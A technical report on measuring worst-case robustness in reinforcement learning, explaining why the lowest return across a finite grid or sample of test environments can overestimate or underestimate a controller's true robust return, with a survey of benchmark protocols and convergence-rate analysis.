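# Why the lowest return across test environments is an unreliable measure of worst-case robustness

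## What does worst-case robustness over an uncertainty set mean?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a high total reward. Much of this training happens in simulators, because experiments on real machines are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous. No simulator matches the world exactly, so a controller that walks well in simulation may fall over on a slightly more slippery floor. Robust reinforcement learning addresses this mismatch by specifying a set of conditions that the controller might meet and judging the controller by how it does under the worst of them.

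The usual way to measure this is to run the controller under a finite number of those conditions, average its reward under each, and report the lowest average. That number estimates the controller's lowest expected reward over all of the conditions, and we need an exact definition of that quantity to see the estimate's faults.

### A walking robot as a decision process

Walker is a standard test problem in MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark suite for robust methods, describes it as a two-legged figure with seven main body parts that moves in a plane. The controller applies a torque at each of six hinges, and the goal is to walk forward.

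Such tasks are modeled as Markov decision processes. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define these with five components: states, actions, rewards, a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition model. For Walker, the states are the positions and speeds of the body parts, and the actions are the torques. A reward follows each step. The transition model, or kernel, gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

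A policy is the rule by which the controller picks its actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. (Experimental papers often report the plain sum over an episode of limited length.) The return of a single episode is random, since at the very least the starting posture varies. For a fixed policy, the expected return under transition model P is

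J(P) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ].

The policy does not appear in the brackets after J because it stays the same while P changes. If the floor is more slippery or the torso is heavier, the same torque in the same posture leads to a different next state.

### The robust return

Walker's unmodified simulator has a floor friction of 0.7 and a torso mass of 3.53. These reference values define the nominal model. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, let the friction range from 0.1 to 4.0 and the mass from 0.1 to 5.0. Each pair of values gives one transition model, and all of them together form the uncertainty set, U: the models under which the policy must perform well. The robust return of the policy is

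J_rob = inf over P in U of J(P).

The infimum is the largest number that no J(P) falls below. Grand-Clément proves that if U is closed and there are finitely many states and actions, some model in U attains the infimum. A worst model therefore exists, though there may be several.

The definition does not relate the worst model to the nominal model, and the set need not even contain the nominal model. In two of the tasks that Tanabe and colleagues built for Hopper, which is similar to Walker but has one leg, the torso mass is at most 3.0, while the reference value is 3.53. J_rob also does not measure performance outside U, so a policy with an excellent robust return over friction and mass may still fail when a motor weakens.

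Grand-Clément traces robust decision processes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Later papers mostly study robustness because transition probabilities have to be estimated from data, and the policy that is best for the estimated probabilities can do poorly under the true ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) write that these estimates are often "far from accurate" and that the best policy can be very sensitive to them. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, raises the same problem and defines a policy's value as its minimum expected reward over the set of plausible models. In small simulated examples with sets built at 95% confidence, Iyengar's robust policies earned about 15% less than ordinary policies under the nominal model, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar called these experiments preliminary, but they show why a designer might accept a lower return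 under the nominal model in exchange for a better worst case.

Walker shows the same sensitivity. Tanabe and colleagues trained policies only at the reference values, then ran them over a grid of 100 combinations of friction and mass. The return averaged about 2,700 over the grid but was only about 280 at the worst combination.

The robust return can also support a guarantee. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build U from past observations so that it contains the true model with a chosen probability 1 − β. If U contains the true model, the true expected return is at least J_rob, because J_rob is the infimum of the expected returns over U. This lower bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − β. (The Walker ranges carry no such probability; Tanabe and colleagues simply set an interval for each parameter.) The lowest return among a handful of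 tested models does not give this guarantee, since the true model may yield a lower return than any of them.

### Evaluating a policy is a separate problem from training one

Much of the literature is about finding a policy with a high robust return, which means maximizing over policies the minimum return over models. Grand-Clément distinguishes this from the "policy evaluation problem", in which the policy is given and only the minimum over models remains to be found. This report concerns the evaluation problem, which is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, meaning that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

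Every policy has a robust return, even one designed without robustness in mind, and the training objective is a poor guide to it. Tanabe and colleagues compared their method, M2TD3, with domain randomization. M2TD3 trains against the worst parameters it can find, while domain randomization draws parameters at random and trains for the average. On a Hopper task with a narrow range of friction, domain randomization had the higher measured worst case, about 3,420 against 2,880. They suspect that M2TD3's max-min optimization had settled on inferior policies. Whatever the cause, a claim that a method is robust can be no more reliable than the evaluation of its worst case.

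### Static and time-varying uncertainty

The friction may stay the same for a whole episode or change at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, treat these as two different problems. Under static uncertainty (they call it stationary), an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks one transition model from U and keeps it. Under time-varying uncertainty, nature may pick a new model from U at each step.

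Tanabe and colleagues assume the static case and give two examples where it is reasonable. In one, a factory makes robot arms that differ slightly from one another, but each arm stays as it was made. In the other, a single arm ages too slowly for the change to matter within one episode. In Iyengar's routing example, delays in a road network may well have changed by the time a traveller returns to the same junction, so a changing model is plausible. A data network runs so fast that the same conditions may persist over many visits.

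The time-varying worst case is never better than the static one, because nature can choose the same model at every step. How much worse it is depends on the shape of U. An uncertainty set is rectangular if nature can choose the transition probabilities for each state, or for each state-action pair, independently of the others. Walker's set is not rectangular in this sense, even though it looks like a rectangle on a plot of friction against mass, because a single friction value affects the transitions out of many states.

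Suppose a policy slips at push-off when friction is low and trips at landing when friction is high, and each fault lowers the episode's return by 100 points. If friction stays constant during an episode, only one fault can occur, so the worst-case loss is 100 points. If friction can change between push-off and landing, both faults can occur in the same episode, and the worst-case loss is 200 points.

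With a rectangular set, the static and time-varying worst cases can coincide. Iyengar proves that they do for any stationary policy, one whose choice of action depends only on the current state, when rewards are discounted over an unlimited horizon. Against such a policy, an adversary choosing the transition models faces its own decision process, and it can do equally well by making the same choice each time a state recurs. Zouitine and colleagues note that the sets in their suite are not rectangular, so the two worst cases may differ there. A reported worst case is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of uncertainty it refers to. J_rob as defined above is the static quantity, because each P in the infimum stays in force for the whole episode.

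### Three sources of variation

Returns vary for three reasons, and the robust return treats each differently.

Even with friction and mass held constant, two episodes of the same policy give different returns, because the starting state varies and the policy or the physics may be random. J(P) is the expected return over this randomness. If the returns in one environment have standard deviation σ, the average of n independent episodes estimates J(P) with a standard error of σ/√n. Since J_rob is built from expectations, a high value doesn't rule out bad individual episodes. A policy could fall in one run out of twenty under every model in U and still have a respectable robust return.

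Returns also vary between environments, because J(P) changes as P varies over U. J_rob is the worst case over this variation, which episodes in a single environment cannot reveal, however many are run.

The third source is training. The same learning algorithm started from a different random seed produces a different policy, with its own J(P) for every P and its own robust return. The spread can be large. Over ten training runs of M2TD3 on the two-parameter Walker task, Tanabe and colleagues report a mean worst-case return of 3,140 with a standard error of 390. Multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of roughly 1,200 between runs, though part of that is measurement noise. The mean describes the training method, and the robust return of the one policy installed in a robot may be far from it.

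Confusing these sources leads to error bars that measure the wrong thing. A standard error over training runs measures how precisely an experiment estimates a method's average measured score. It doesn't show whether the tests reached the worst model in U. If every run is tested in the same environments, all ten scores can overestimate the worst-case return.

### The sampled minimum and its two errors

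Now take one policy. An evaluator picks K transition models P₁, …, P_K from U, the test environments, and runs n episodes in each. Write R_k for the average return in environment k. The sampled minimum is

R_min = min(R₁, …, R_K).

Tanabe and colleagues use n = 30 and, for the two-parameter Walker task, K = 100, for a total of 3,000 episodes per policy. They reasonably call the result "an estimate of the worst-case performance", but readers are mistaken if they treat it as the true worst-case performance.

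Between R_min and J_rob stands a third number, the lowest true expected return among the tested environments:

J_low = min(J(P₁), …, J(P_K)).

An evaluator would obtain J_low by running infinitely many episodes in each of the K environments. Adding and subtracting it gives an identity for the error of the sampled minimum:

R_min − J_rob = (R_min − J_low) + (J_low − J_rob).

The first bracket comes from having finitely many episodes. It can be positive in a single evaluation, but it is negative on average whenever noise can change which environment comes out lowest, because the minimum tends to select environments whose measured returns were low by chance. The expected size of this shortfall is the selection bias, which makes the policy look worse than it is.

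The second bracket, the coverage gap, arises because only finitely many environments are tested. It is never negative, since the lowest value over some of the models in U cannot be below the infimum over all of them. A positive gap makes the policy look more robust than it is. The gap is zero only if the policy's value in one of the tested environments equals that infimum.

An example with invented figures shows how noise and the coverage gap interact. A Walker policy has a robust return of 1,800, which it reaches at a combination of friction and mass that lies between the points of the test grid. The worst environment on the grid has a true expected return of 2,100, but the reported minimum is 1,950. The coverage gap raises the reported value by 300 and noise lowers it by 150, so the result is 150 too high. If the evaluator then runs far more episodes in each environment, the noise disappears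 and the reported minimum becomes 2,100. The measurement is more precise, but its error has doubled to 300. With fewer episodes, the minimum would have been noisier and might have matched the correct value of 1,800 by chance.

The evaluator can observe only one of the three numbers in the identity, R_min, so a reported minimum of 1,950 is equally compatible with a robust return well above or well below it. Even the sign of the error depends on where the K environments lie in U, how many episodes the evaluator ran in each, and how sharply the return drops between the tested points.

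## How do robust reinforcement learning papers measure it?

Papers on robust reinforcement learning mostly define the worst case the same way but measure it differently. Some report the lowest return measured across a grid of test environments. Others define the robust return but then report a curve, a mean or the return under a single disturbance. These results can be useful, but they don't estimate the robust return.

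### The M2TD3 grid

Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks built from six machines simulated in MuJoCo: Walker, Hopper, the four-legged Ant, HalfCheetah, a humanoid that has to stand up, and a cart that balances a pole. Each task has one, two or three uncertain physical parameters.

They test each policy on every combination of ten equally spaced values of each uncertain parameter. One parameter gives 10 environments, two give 100 and three give 1,000. They run the policy for 30 episodes in each environment, average the returns for that environment and keep the lowest average. They train each method ten times and report the mean and standard error of the ten minima.

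The published figure thus estimates the average robust return, under static uncertainty, of the policies a method produces. Averaging over ten runs does not remove the coverage gap or the selection bias.

With three parameters, the procedure takes 30,000 episodes per policy. A Walker episode can last 1,000 steps, so an evaluation may need 30 million simulator steps, compared with five million to train the policy. The grid is still coarse. In the Walker tasks, neighboring friction values are about 0.4 apart, while the nominal friction is only 0.7.

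Tanabe and colleagues also report the mean return over the whole grid, and the choice of statistic often decides which method looks better. Three of the two-parameter tasks show this for M2TD3 and domain randomization (DR):

| Task and uncertain parameters | Lowest average: M2TD3 | Lowest average: DR | Grid mean: M2TD3 | Grid mean: DR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant: torso and leg mass | 4,130 | 1,640 | 5,440 | 6,320 |
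| HalfCheetah: friction and torso mass | 2,610 | 2,120 | 4,350 | 5,790 |
| Inverted pendulum: pole and cart mass | 356 | 57 | 613 | 918 |

Over all 19 tasks, M2TD3 has the higher minimum in 13 and domain randomization has the higher mean in 13. The order flips between the two tables in seven tasks. (A few comparisons are too close to call. On HalfCheetah with only friction uncertain, the minima are 3,140 and 3,190, with standard errors of 100 and 80.)

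A mean can hide a failure. On the pendulum task where only the pole's mass is uncertain, M2TD3 and domain randomization have similar grid means, 966 and 932, but their minima are 822 and 318. The domain randomization policies do well over most of the range but badly when the pole is light.

Evaluators must also choose whether to take the minimum before or after averaging over training runs. Suppose one run produces a policy that earns 1,000 at low friction and 3,000 at high friction, and a second run produces the reverse. Each policy has a worst case of 1,000, so the mean of the minima is 1,000. If the evaluator averages the two policies' returns first, the result is 2,000 at both frictions, so the minimum is 2,000, a worst case that neither policy achieves. Tanabe and colleagues define the minimum for each policy separately, which is the right order for their table. However, their plots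 of return against parameter value show the average over runs, with a dashed line at its lowest point, which can be well above the value in the table.

### Later uses of the grid

In 2024, Zouitine and colleagues turned this procedure into reusable software with the RRLS suite. They standardized it because results can vary a lot with choices that seem minor, such as the random seed, the starting state and the collection of test environments. The software takes an uncertainty set and returns a uniform mesh of environments. Users can set how fine the mesh is, and there is a default for each of the sets taken from the M2TD3 tasks.

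Zouitine and colleagues' own experiments use the three-parameter sets, with ten training seeds and five episodes per seed in each environment. Using five episodes instead of 30 makes the standard error of each environment's average about 2.4 times as large. It also makes the evaluation practical to run, since five episodes of 1,000 steps at each of 1,000 grid points take five million steps, as many as training. They describe their scores as averages over seeds and episodes "for each transition kernel", so it is unclear whether they take the minimum before or after averaging over seeds.

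RRLS includes other uncertainty sets that have too many dimensions to test with a grid. In one Ant task, the uncertain quantities are six components of the forces on the torso and legs, so a grid with ten values of each would contain a million environments.

The suite's tables don't give returns. They give a normalized score,

(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|,

where v is the method's result and TD3 is the standard algorithm that M2TD3 extends, trained only on the nominal model. TD3 therefore scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it beats TD3. On the two-parameter Walker task of Tanabe and colleagues, the minima are about 280 for TD3, 3,140 for M2TD3 and 2,310 for domain randomization, which gives domain randomization a score of 0.71.

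This normalization makes tasks with different reward scales comparable, but readers can no longer tell what return the policy earns in its worst environment. Each worst-case score also depends on three noisy minima instead of one. When M2TD3 barely beats TD3, the denominator is small, so ordinary noise produces large differences in score. That seems to have happened with the humanoid in RRLS, where M2TD3 scores 1.0 ± 3.32 and domain randomization 0.04 ± 4.1. Zouitine and colleagues say that such variances prevent statistical conclusions in many of their environments.

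RRLS has a separate test for time-varying uncertainty. Two methods in the suite, RARL and NR-MDP, train an adversary together with the policy. RARL's adversary applies external forces to the robot, while NR-MDP's interferes with the policy's actions. The test runs each policy against its own adversary for ten episodes. The expected return is at best an upper bound on the time-varying worst case, since a stronger adversary might lower it further. The two methods also face different uncertainty sets, and Zouitine and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking.

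Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) use the same normalized score in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*. Their method, IWOCS, repeatedly searches for a bad transition model and trains a new policy for it. They evaluate the final policies on uniform grids, with 100 environments for two parameters and 1,000 for three, and average over ten seeds. They copy the competing methods' scores from Tanabe and colleagues instead of rerunning those methods. The comparison is fair only if the two evaluations match in every detail that affects a minimum, including the number of episodes per environment and the position of the grid points.

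Equally spaced test points can still leave out the upper end of a range. Zouitine and colleagues list the worst environments that IWOCS found during training for the humanoid with uncertain torso and foot masses. The listed torso masses are all 0.1 plus whole multiples of 1.59, and the largest is 14.41, although the range in RRLS extends to 16.0. The largest foot mass is 7.21, in a range that extends to 8.0. These values fit a grid of ten points that starts at the lower limit and stops one step short of the upper limit. The worst environment listed for the initial policy has the highest listed value of both masses, which puts it next to the part of the set that such a grid leaves out. A grid that included the upper limits might well have given a lower minimum for the same policy.

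The wording has also changed. Tanabe and colleagues call their minimum an estimate, whereas RRLS and IWOCS report their results as "worst-case performance" and "worst-case scores".

### Curves, means and single disturbances

Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, plot return against the size of a perturbation. Their method, EWoK, trains a policy in the nominal simulator, but it samples several possible next states and favors those with a low estimated return under the policy. They then test the policy while changing one quantity, such as the length of a pole or the damping of Walker's joints.

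A curve shows more than a minimum does. On Walker's running task, for example, EWoK earns less than the ordinary algorithm under the nominal model and more as the perturbation grows, and the curves show where they cross. But Wang and colleagues change the physical parameters one at a time, so their curves don't show what happens when a long thigh is combined with stiff joints. The theory behind the method also concerns models within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of the nominal model, and Wang and colleagues point out that their realistic perturbations don't follow it. The lowest point on a curve is therefore not an estimate of the robust return over the set of models in the theory.

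Each point on these curves is an interquartile mean over training runs, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. The 95% bootstrap intervals around it describe the uncertainty from having few runs. The interquartile mean is a sensible way to describe a typical run, but a method that fails completely in one run out of ten can still have an excellent curve.

The largest of the recent benchmarks, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), states the classical max-min objective but measures average performance. It implements 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones and uses 273 perturbation configurations. Its main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 configurations, half of them for algorithms that learn by interacting with a simulator and half for algorithms that learn from recorded data. The comparison uses five training seeds and 20 episodes per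 condition.

Chen and colleagues convert each result to a score on a scale where 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns. For Hopper, 0 corresponds to a random policy's return of −20, and 100 to an expert policy's return of 3,234. They average the scores over the settings of each factor, then over the factors in each task, and then over tasks. They also sort the settings into four levels of severity. Hopper's gravity, for example, differs from its nominal value by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the most severe. The robust algorithms score 10.3 points higher than the standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points higher at the most severe.

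That shows how the advantage shrinks as conditions get worse, but even the score at the most severe level is an average over many conditions, which can hide a failure in one of them. For example, a hypothetical policy that scores 90 in nine environments and 0 in the tenth has a mean of 81, so it beats a policy that scores 80 in all ten. A mean is much less sensitive to noise than a minimum, and Chen and colleagues use the same fixed conditions for every algorithm they compare. However, the true mean over environments in U can never be lower than the robust return, and it may be far higher.

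The main comparison also varies one factor at a time. Hopper has three factors with eight settings each, which makes 24 perturbed environments, while combining the settings in every possible way would make 512. Chen and colleagues tested combined disturbances separately, with one strong algorithm of each kind on Hopper and on an object-pushing task. Combined disturbances lowered returns more than any single one did, and both algorithms fell below half of their nominal scores. Returns under single disturbances are thus a poor guide to how low the return can go.

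The benchmark *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026) corrupts the observations that the policy receives instead of changing the transition model, so its results concern a different kind of robustness. It tests each of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense at five attack strengths, including zero, with three seeds and 40 episodes per seed at each strength. It then summarizes each combination in one number, the area under the curve of return against attack strength divided by the corresponding area without an attack.

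This ratio can also be high when the policy fails in the worst case. If a policy keeps its full return up to half of the maximum strength and its return then falls linearly to zero, the ratio is 0.75. A weak policy can also get a high ratio. On a lunar landing task, an agent with no defense scored as high as 1.47 under attack. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to the policy being so weak to begin with that small perturbations sometimes helped it, rather than to robustness.

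Their software can also compute a low percentile of the returns and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, but their results table includes only the area ratio. The software computes CVaR from a list of episodes, so it measures performance in unlucky episodes. A CVaR over environments would measure performance under unfavorable transition models, and the two CVaRs can differ greatly for the same policy.

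*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks in which a disturbance can affect the observations, rewards, actions or environment itself, either during both training and testing or during testing alone. It usually measures robustness by performance in the deployment environment, and mentions CVaR and the worst case under shifted environments as alternatives. For a chosen disturbance, the usual measure is a well-defined expected return that can be estimated precisely with enough episodes. It corresponds to J(P) for one transition model P, so it involves no minimum and no selection bias, but it cannot show how much lower the return would be under another transition model.

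### The protocols side by side

The table gives the number of episodes where the main text of a paper states it.

| Source | Test environments | How chosen | Episodes in each, per trained policy | Statistic | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3, Tanabe and colleagues | 10, 100 or 1,000 | Ten equally spaced values per parameter | 30 | Lowest average return, then mean over ten training runs | Average robust return of a method's policies, static uncertainty |
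| RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues | Adjustable | Uniform mesh over the parameter ranges | 5 | Lowest average return, normalized by TD3 and M2TD3 | Worst-case gain over TD3, relative to M2TD3's gain |
| IWOCS, Zouitine and colleagues | 100 or 1,000 | Uniform grid | – | Same normalized score as RRLS | Same relative gain, with competitors' scores from the M2TD3 paper |
| EWoK, Wang and colleagues | Several per curve | One noise level or physical parameter at a time | – | Interquartile mean over training runs | Return of a typical run at each tested perturbation |
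| RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues | 220 in the main comparison, 273 in all | Fixed list, four levels of severity | 20 | Mean normalized score | Average return over the listed conditions |
| RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues | Five attack strengths per combination | Fixed strengths of observation attack | 120 | Normalized area under the curve | Average return over attack strengths, relative to no attack |
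| Robust Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues | One per chosen disturbance | User's choice of task and disturbance | – | Return in the deployment environment | Expected return under that disturbance |

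## Why does a finite sample of environments miss the worst one?

Each published minimum is taken over 10 to 1,000 test environments, but a range of frictions and masses contains infinitely many. To isolate the effect of testing so few, suppose the evaluator can run unlimited episodes in each tested environment. The sampled minimum then equals J_low, and its only error is the coverage gap, J_low − J_rob.

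### Small failure regions

Suppose a policy fails on a share p of the uncertainty set, and the evaluator draws N test environments independently and uniformly from the set. Each draw misses the failure region with probability 1 − p, so all N miss it with probability

(1 − p)^N.

With a failure rate of p = 0.1% and N = 1,000 sampled environments, a sample contains one failing environment on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none.

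The same formula gives the number of environments needed. Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022) show in *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* that keeping the probability of a miss below γ takes ln γ / ln(1 − p) draws, which is close to −ln γ / p when p is small. A 95% chance of hitting the region therefore takes about 3/p environments, which is 3,000 if the policy fails on 0.1% of the set and 30,000 if it fails on 0.01%.

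The formula does not depend on how large the failure is. A policy's 50-point loss on 0.1% of the set is as likely to go unnoticed as a loss of its whole return there, but the coverage gap is 50 points in the first case and the whole return in the second.

The share p also depends on how the evaluator draws the environments, because an uncertainty set doesn't assign them probabilities. In *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, Chen and Zhou (1998) use the sampled minimum in control engineering because the exact minimum can be NP-hard to compute. They note that an engineer can treat the uncertain parameters as random for the test, even if they aren't random in reality. The engineer then has to choose the distribution, and that choice can matter a great deal.

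Suppose a Walker policy falls whenever friction is below 0.2, and friction in the environment set ranges from 0.1 to 4.0. Uniform draws land below 0.2 about 2.6% of the time, while draws that are uniform on a logarithmic scale do so 19% of the time. The policy's robust return is the same under both schemes, but with 20 environments, the first misses the failure with probability 59% and the second with probability 1.6%.

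### How a missed failure reverses a ranking

Policy A earns 2,000 in every environment. Policy B earns 3,000 in all but 0.5% of them, where it earns 0. Their robust returns are 2,000 and 0, so A is better by this criterion.

An evaluator who tests both A and B in 100 random environments misses B's failure region with probability 0.995^100, or about 61%. B's lowest sampled return is then 3,000, which wrongly ranks it above A by 1,000 points. The ranking is correct in the other 39% of evaluations. The evaluator would need 598 environments to bring the probability of the wrong ranking below 5%. Reporting the mean as well would not reveal the error, because B's true mean over the set is 2,985.

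Comparing more policies makes the problem worse. Suppose A is compared with five policies like B, each with its own failure region covering 0.5% of the set and each tested in its own 100 random environments. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the five has no failures in its tests, so A almost never ranks first. Choosing the policy with the highest sampled minimum favors policies whose failures the tests happened to miss.

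Adding environments gives no early warning either. B's sampled minimum stays at 3,000 until the sample includes a failing environment, then drops to 0. If the first 50 environments show no failure, there is a 78% chance that the next 50 will show none. An evaluator who sees the same minimum at 50 and at 100 environments could easily conclude that it has settled.

### A worst case in a corner of the set

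The lowest sampled return can be far above the true minimum even when the return changes gradually across environments and the policy has no distinct failure region. This happens when the worst case requires many parameters to be unfavorable at once.

Consider a robot that crosses a corridor in ten steps. At step i it slips with probability sᵢ. A slip ends the episode with a return of 0, and reaching the far end gives a return of 1, so the expected return is the probability of success:

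J = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s₁₀).

Each of the ten slip probabilities can take any value from 0.05 to 0.15, independently of the others. The possible models therefore form a ten-dimensional cube, and the worst model is the corner where all ten probabilities equal 0.15. The robot succeeds there with probability 0.85^10 ≈ 0.197.

If an evaluator draws 1,000 models at random, with each slip probability uniform over its range, the lowest success probability among them is typically about 0.25. (The median of the sampled minimum is 0.253, which follows from the share of the cube where J is below a given value.) The evaluator would then report a worst case of about 25%, when the true one is just under 20%.

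A finite sample misses the worst model because the high and low slip probabilities within each random model average out. The average of a model's ten slip probabilities has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of only 0.009. Even in the worst of 1,000 models, this average is about 0.13, well short of the 0.15 at the corner. Only about one model in 1.4 billion is close enough to the corner to have a success probability below 0.21.

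The gap between the sampled minimum and the worst case grows with more steps. In a 50-step corridor with each slip probability between 0.01 and 0.03, the worst-case return is 0.97^50 ≈ 0.22, close to the previous one, but the lowest return among 1,000 random models is about 0.32. This sampled minimum covers 31% of the distance from the return at the center of the set to the return at the worst corner, compared with 63% in the ten-step corridor.

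The gap between the lowest sampled return and the true worst case depends on the number of separately uncertain quantities rather than the number of steps. If one floor covering determined the slip probability for all ten steps, the set would have a single parameter, and the lowest return among 1,000 random models would typically be within about 0.0002 of the true worst case.

Because slipping is always harmful in the corridor, a tester can set every slip probability to its maximum and test that one model instead of sampling. The worst combination of parameters is rarely so obvious in a simulated robot, where a heavier torso may make the robot steadier with one gait but make it fall with another.

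### How fast the gap shrinks

How much would more environments help? Write V(g) for the probability that a random environment has a true expected return within g of the robust return. The coverage gap exceeds g exactly when all N environments miss this low-return region, so

probability that the gap exceeds g = (1 − V(g))^N.

The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) gives a more general form of this formula, in which each draw may come from a different distribution. The formula implies that the gap is typically about equal to the g for which V(g) = 1/N, where all N draws miss the region with a probability of about 37%. How quickly the gap shrinks therefore depends on how quickly the volume of the low-return region shrinks as g decreases.

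Suppose there are d uncertain parameters, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the evaluator samples them uniformly.

**A smooth minimum inside the set.** Close to such a minimum the return rises with the square of the distance r from the worst environment. In the simplest case, J ≈ J_rob + c r² for some constant c. The return is then within g of J_rob when r is at most √(g/c), so the low-return region is a ball with that radius. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume v_d r^d, where v_d is the volume of the ball of radius 1. Hence

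V(g) = v_d (g/c)^(d/2).

Setting this equal to 1/N gives

g ≈ c (v_d N)^(−2/d),

and the gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d).

Meunier, Legheraba and colleagues (2021) prove in *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* that this rate is exact up to a constant factor. They consider functions with a single minimum strictly inside a ball, including three-times continuously differentiable functions that curve upward in every direction at the minimum. They bound such a function above and below by two quadratic functions with the same lowest point, one steeper than the other. For each quadratic, integrating the probability that every sample misses the low region gives an expected gap proportional to N^(−2/d), so the function between them has the same rate.

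**A corner with a linear slope.** Let uᵢ be the distance of parameter i from its worst limit. Near the corner, J ≈ J_rob + b₁u₁ + … + b_d u_d, where each slope bᵢ is positive. The environments within g of the worst case form a simplex, the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, which reaches a distance g/bᵢ along axis i. Its volume is

V(g) = g^d / (d! b₁b₂ … b_d).

Setting this equal to 1/N gives

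g ≈ (d! b₁b₂ … b_d / N)^(1/d),

so the gap shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d).

We can check the formula on the ten-step corridor. At the slope J has in the corner, moving one slip probability across its full range changes J by 0.0232, so every bᵢ is 0.0232. For N = 1,000, the formula gives a gap of 0.053, and the actual gap is 0.056. Testing a million models, a thousand times as many, only reduces the gap by about half, to about 0.027.

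The table shows how many times as many random environments it takes to halve the gap.

| Uncertain parameters | Smooth minimum inside the set | Corner with a linear slope |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

In many worst cases, some parameters are at a limit and others are not. For example, the worst friction may be at its lower limit while the worst mass is between its limits. If k of the d parameters are at a limit and the return is smooth in the others, multiplying the corresponding powers of g gives a volume proportional to g^((d+k)/2), and the gap shrinks as N^(−2/(d+k)).

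The slower rate also holds as a guarantee under a much weaker assumption. Suppose that the return changes by at most L points per unit of distance in the parameters, a condition known as Lipschitz continuity. Every environment within distance r of the worst one then has a return within Lr of J_rob, so the gap can exceed Lr only if all the draws miss that neighborhood. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) use this argument in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach and an Extension* to bound the difference between a sampled and a true worst case, for problems in which an optimizer also chooses a decision. The probability of landing in the neighborhood is proportional to r^d, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/d), up to a constant. The number of samples needed for a given precision grows exponentially with d, which Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call the curse of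 dimensionality. (A known value of L also gives a lower bound on the robust return, which is a way of computing bounds rather than sampling.)

### With many parameters, even these rates are optimistic

The formulas assume that the low-return region fits inside the uncertainty set, which is true with few parameters and many samples. With many parameters, a region wide enough for a sample to be likely to hit it would have much of its volume outside the set, where no samples fall.

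In the 50-step corridor, the corner formula predicts a gap of 0.076 for 1,000 models, but the actual gap is about 0.10. At that size, the simplex extends far beyond the limits of the slip probabilities, and the return is no longer close to linear.

Noonan and Zhigljavsky measured how large this error can get. They placed a target point at random in a cube with sides of length 1 and asked how many random points are needed for at least one to land within a given distance of the target with probability 90%. In 20 dimensions, for a distance of 0.9, the formula based on the volume of a whole ball gives 734 points, but the true number is about 54,000. For a distance of 1.0, the figures are 89 and 10,800.

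Those distances are close to the full range of a parameter. In ten dimensions, 1,000 random points leave a tenth of the cube more than 0.61 away from the nearest sampled point. Using 100,000 points reduces this distance only to 0.36. In 50 dimensions, the same hundredfold increase reduces it from 2.26 to 1.96.

Spreading the points more evenly helps little. Noonan and Zhigljavsky tried Sobol points, a standard deterministic sequence designed to fill a cube without clumps or holes. These points covered the cube slightly better than random points in low dimensions, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 20 dimensions.

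Drawing the points from a smaller cube around the center did help. In 50 dimensions, 700 points from a central cube with sides of 0.4 came within a distance of 2 of the target as reliably as 50,000 points from the whole cube. This method works well for landing moderately close to a target that could be anywhere, but it can make a robustness test less reliable. In the corridor, drawing slip probabilities only from the middle of their range would exclude the most slippery floors and raise the lowest sampled return. Sampling models that are closer to the worst one on average does not help if they all have better returns.

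### Why grids behave differently

A grid chooses models in a fixed pattern instead of at random, so its errors depend on where the grid points are. If the grid includes both limits of every parameter, it includes every corner of the set, and the coverage gap is zero when the worst case is at a corner. In the ten-step corridor, a grid with only the two extreme values for each slip probability has 2^10 = 1,024 models, about as many as the random sample, and it finds the worst case exactly.

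A grid loses this advantage if it stops short of a limit, as the one used to train IWOCS appears to have done. The gap at a corner is then proportional to the distance between the last grid value and the limit.

For a smooth minimum inside the set, the gap shrinks no faster with a grid than with random sampling. If neighboring grid values are a distance h apart, the closest grid point is at most h√d/2 from the worst environment. The return at a distance r from that environment is J ≈ J_rob + c r², so the gap is at most c d h²/4. A grid of N points in d dimensions has a spacing of about N^(−1/d), so the gap again shrinks as N^(−2/d).

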